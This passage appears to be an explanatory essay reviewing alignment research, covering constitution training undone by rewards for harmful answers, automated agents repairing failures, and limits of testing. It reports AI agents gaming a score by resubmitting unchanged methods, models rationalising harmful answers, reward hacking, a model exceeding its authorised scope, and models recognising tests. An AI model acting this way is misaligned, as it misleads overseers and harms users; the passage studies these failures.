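Barnett and colleagues expect training to produce roughly what developers intend. They give the example that someone who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to charge interest on loans will almost certainly come to agree. S.K. objects that such predictions fail for extramarital sex. Both may be right, because upbringing can shape what people condemn more reliably than what they do.

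Khursheed and colleagues found a similar gap in a language model. They trained the small open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, a short document with five rules. Three rules were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were preferences for America and for certain cheeses, which the model had not had before, so it was easy to see whether the training worked. After training, the model almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. Models whose constitution gave a reason for the rules also cited that reason when asked about their choices.

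This result is close to what the researchers intended, so it is evidence against any claim that training never produces its target. But in a separate test of harmful actions, two of the three versions did somewhat worse than the original model.

The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded them for answering harmful requests worded in a particular style. After 60 training steps, the rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in the original model and reached 60% in the models with a constitution. After 120 steps, the rates were almost the same. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65%.

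The constitution still influenced how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules did not apply, in one case because the item was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. Reminding the models of the constitution didn't restore their refusals.

Some of the earlier training survived. After learning to hack rewards in programming tasks, the models trained on a constitution still hacked less than the original model on short written tasks. A model can therefore learn roughly what its developers intend and partly lose it when later training rewards something else. Whether mismatch is the default depends a good deal on how often developers' rewards conflict with the character they want, and developers can influence this.

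### Repairing known failures

The evolution analogy supports a prediction of catastrophe only if developers fail to find or repair the mismatch between the values they intended and the values a model learned. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could make such repairs. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and trying each on a small model for about 30 minutes.

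A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one, averaged over three to five benchmarks. The researchers used a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the other scores √(0.4 × 0.1) = 20%, while a method that closes 80% on one and nothing on the other scores zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

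For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the original. Optimising for a single benchmark did not generalise, so the variety of tests mattered, as it did in CoinRun.

After 6.4 hours on average, the agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on every failure the researchers had proposed ideas for. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

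In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released.

These results are the strongest evidence here against the pessimists' view that failures are hard to repair. Gillen's defence of the book relied on fixes being hard to find and failing to generalise, but the fixes for these ten failures weren't hard to find, and they did generalise. However, Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the experiments with constitutions suggest they might not.

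The agents were supposed to repair models, but they also occasionally cheated to get a higher score. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. The monitor detected no cheating in the methods that Chen and colleagues report, but we don't know how much it missed.

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This shows that testing can catch a serious failure in a very capable model before release, but that OpenAI's training had not prevented it.

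### What present experiments cannot reach

None of these experiments puts a model in a position where it could take over and knows that it could. Tests can only simulate that choice, and capable models sometimes recognise the simulation. In one of Højmark and colleagues' trials, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and sided with the user. We can't tell from that answer what it would have done if it hadn't recognised the test. The conclusion that a mismatch will be catastrophic therefore depends on arguments about much more powerful systems.

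The experiments also don't show how often ordinary training produces a mismatch. Researchers could in principle measure this, because training, unlike human evolution, can be repeated. But most of these researchers set out to create or remove a failure, so the rates they found are specific to the conditions they chose. A better estimate would require training many models the way companies do and choosing the tests in advance.

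Automated repair has a similar limit because it needs a benchmark. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may first appear in the most capable models, or be too rare in weaker ones for anyone to have written a test for them. Others might appear only after days of work, which would make each experiment slow and expensive.

Barnett and colleagues expect developers to learn about such failures gradually. They think many AIs will be neither powerless nor unstoppable, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, so developers could observe these systems and correct what goes wrong. This assumes that the problems will be visible in time. S.K. answers with *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which one of the intermediate AIs is misaligned and nobody notices, because people can no longer read its reasoning. The story is not evidence that this will happen, but it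 illustrates how the assumption could fail. Højmark and colleagues' method could help to check the assumption as models improve, since it compares models' behavior without requiring anyone to read their reasoning.
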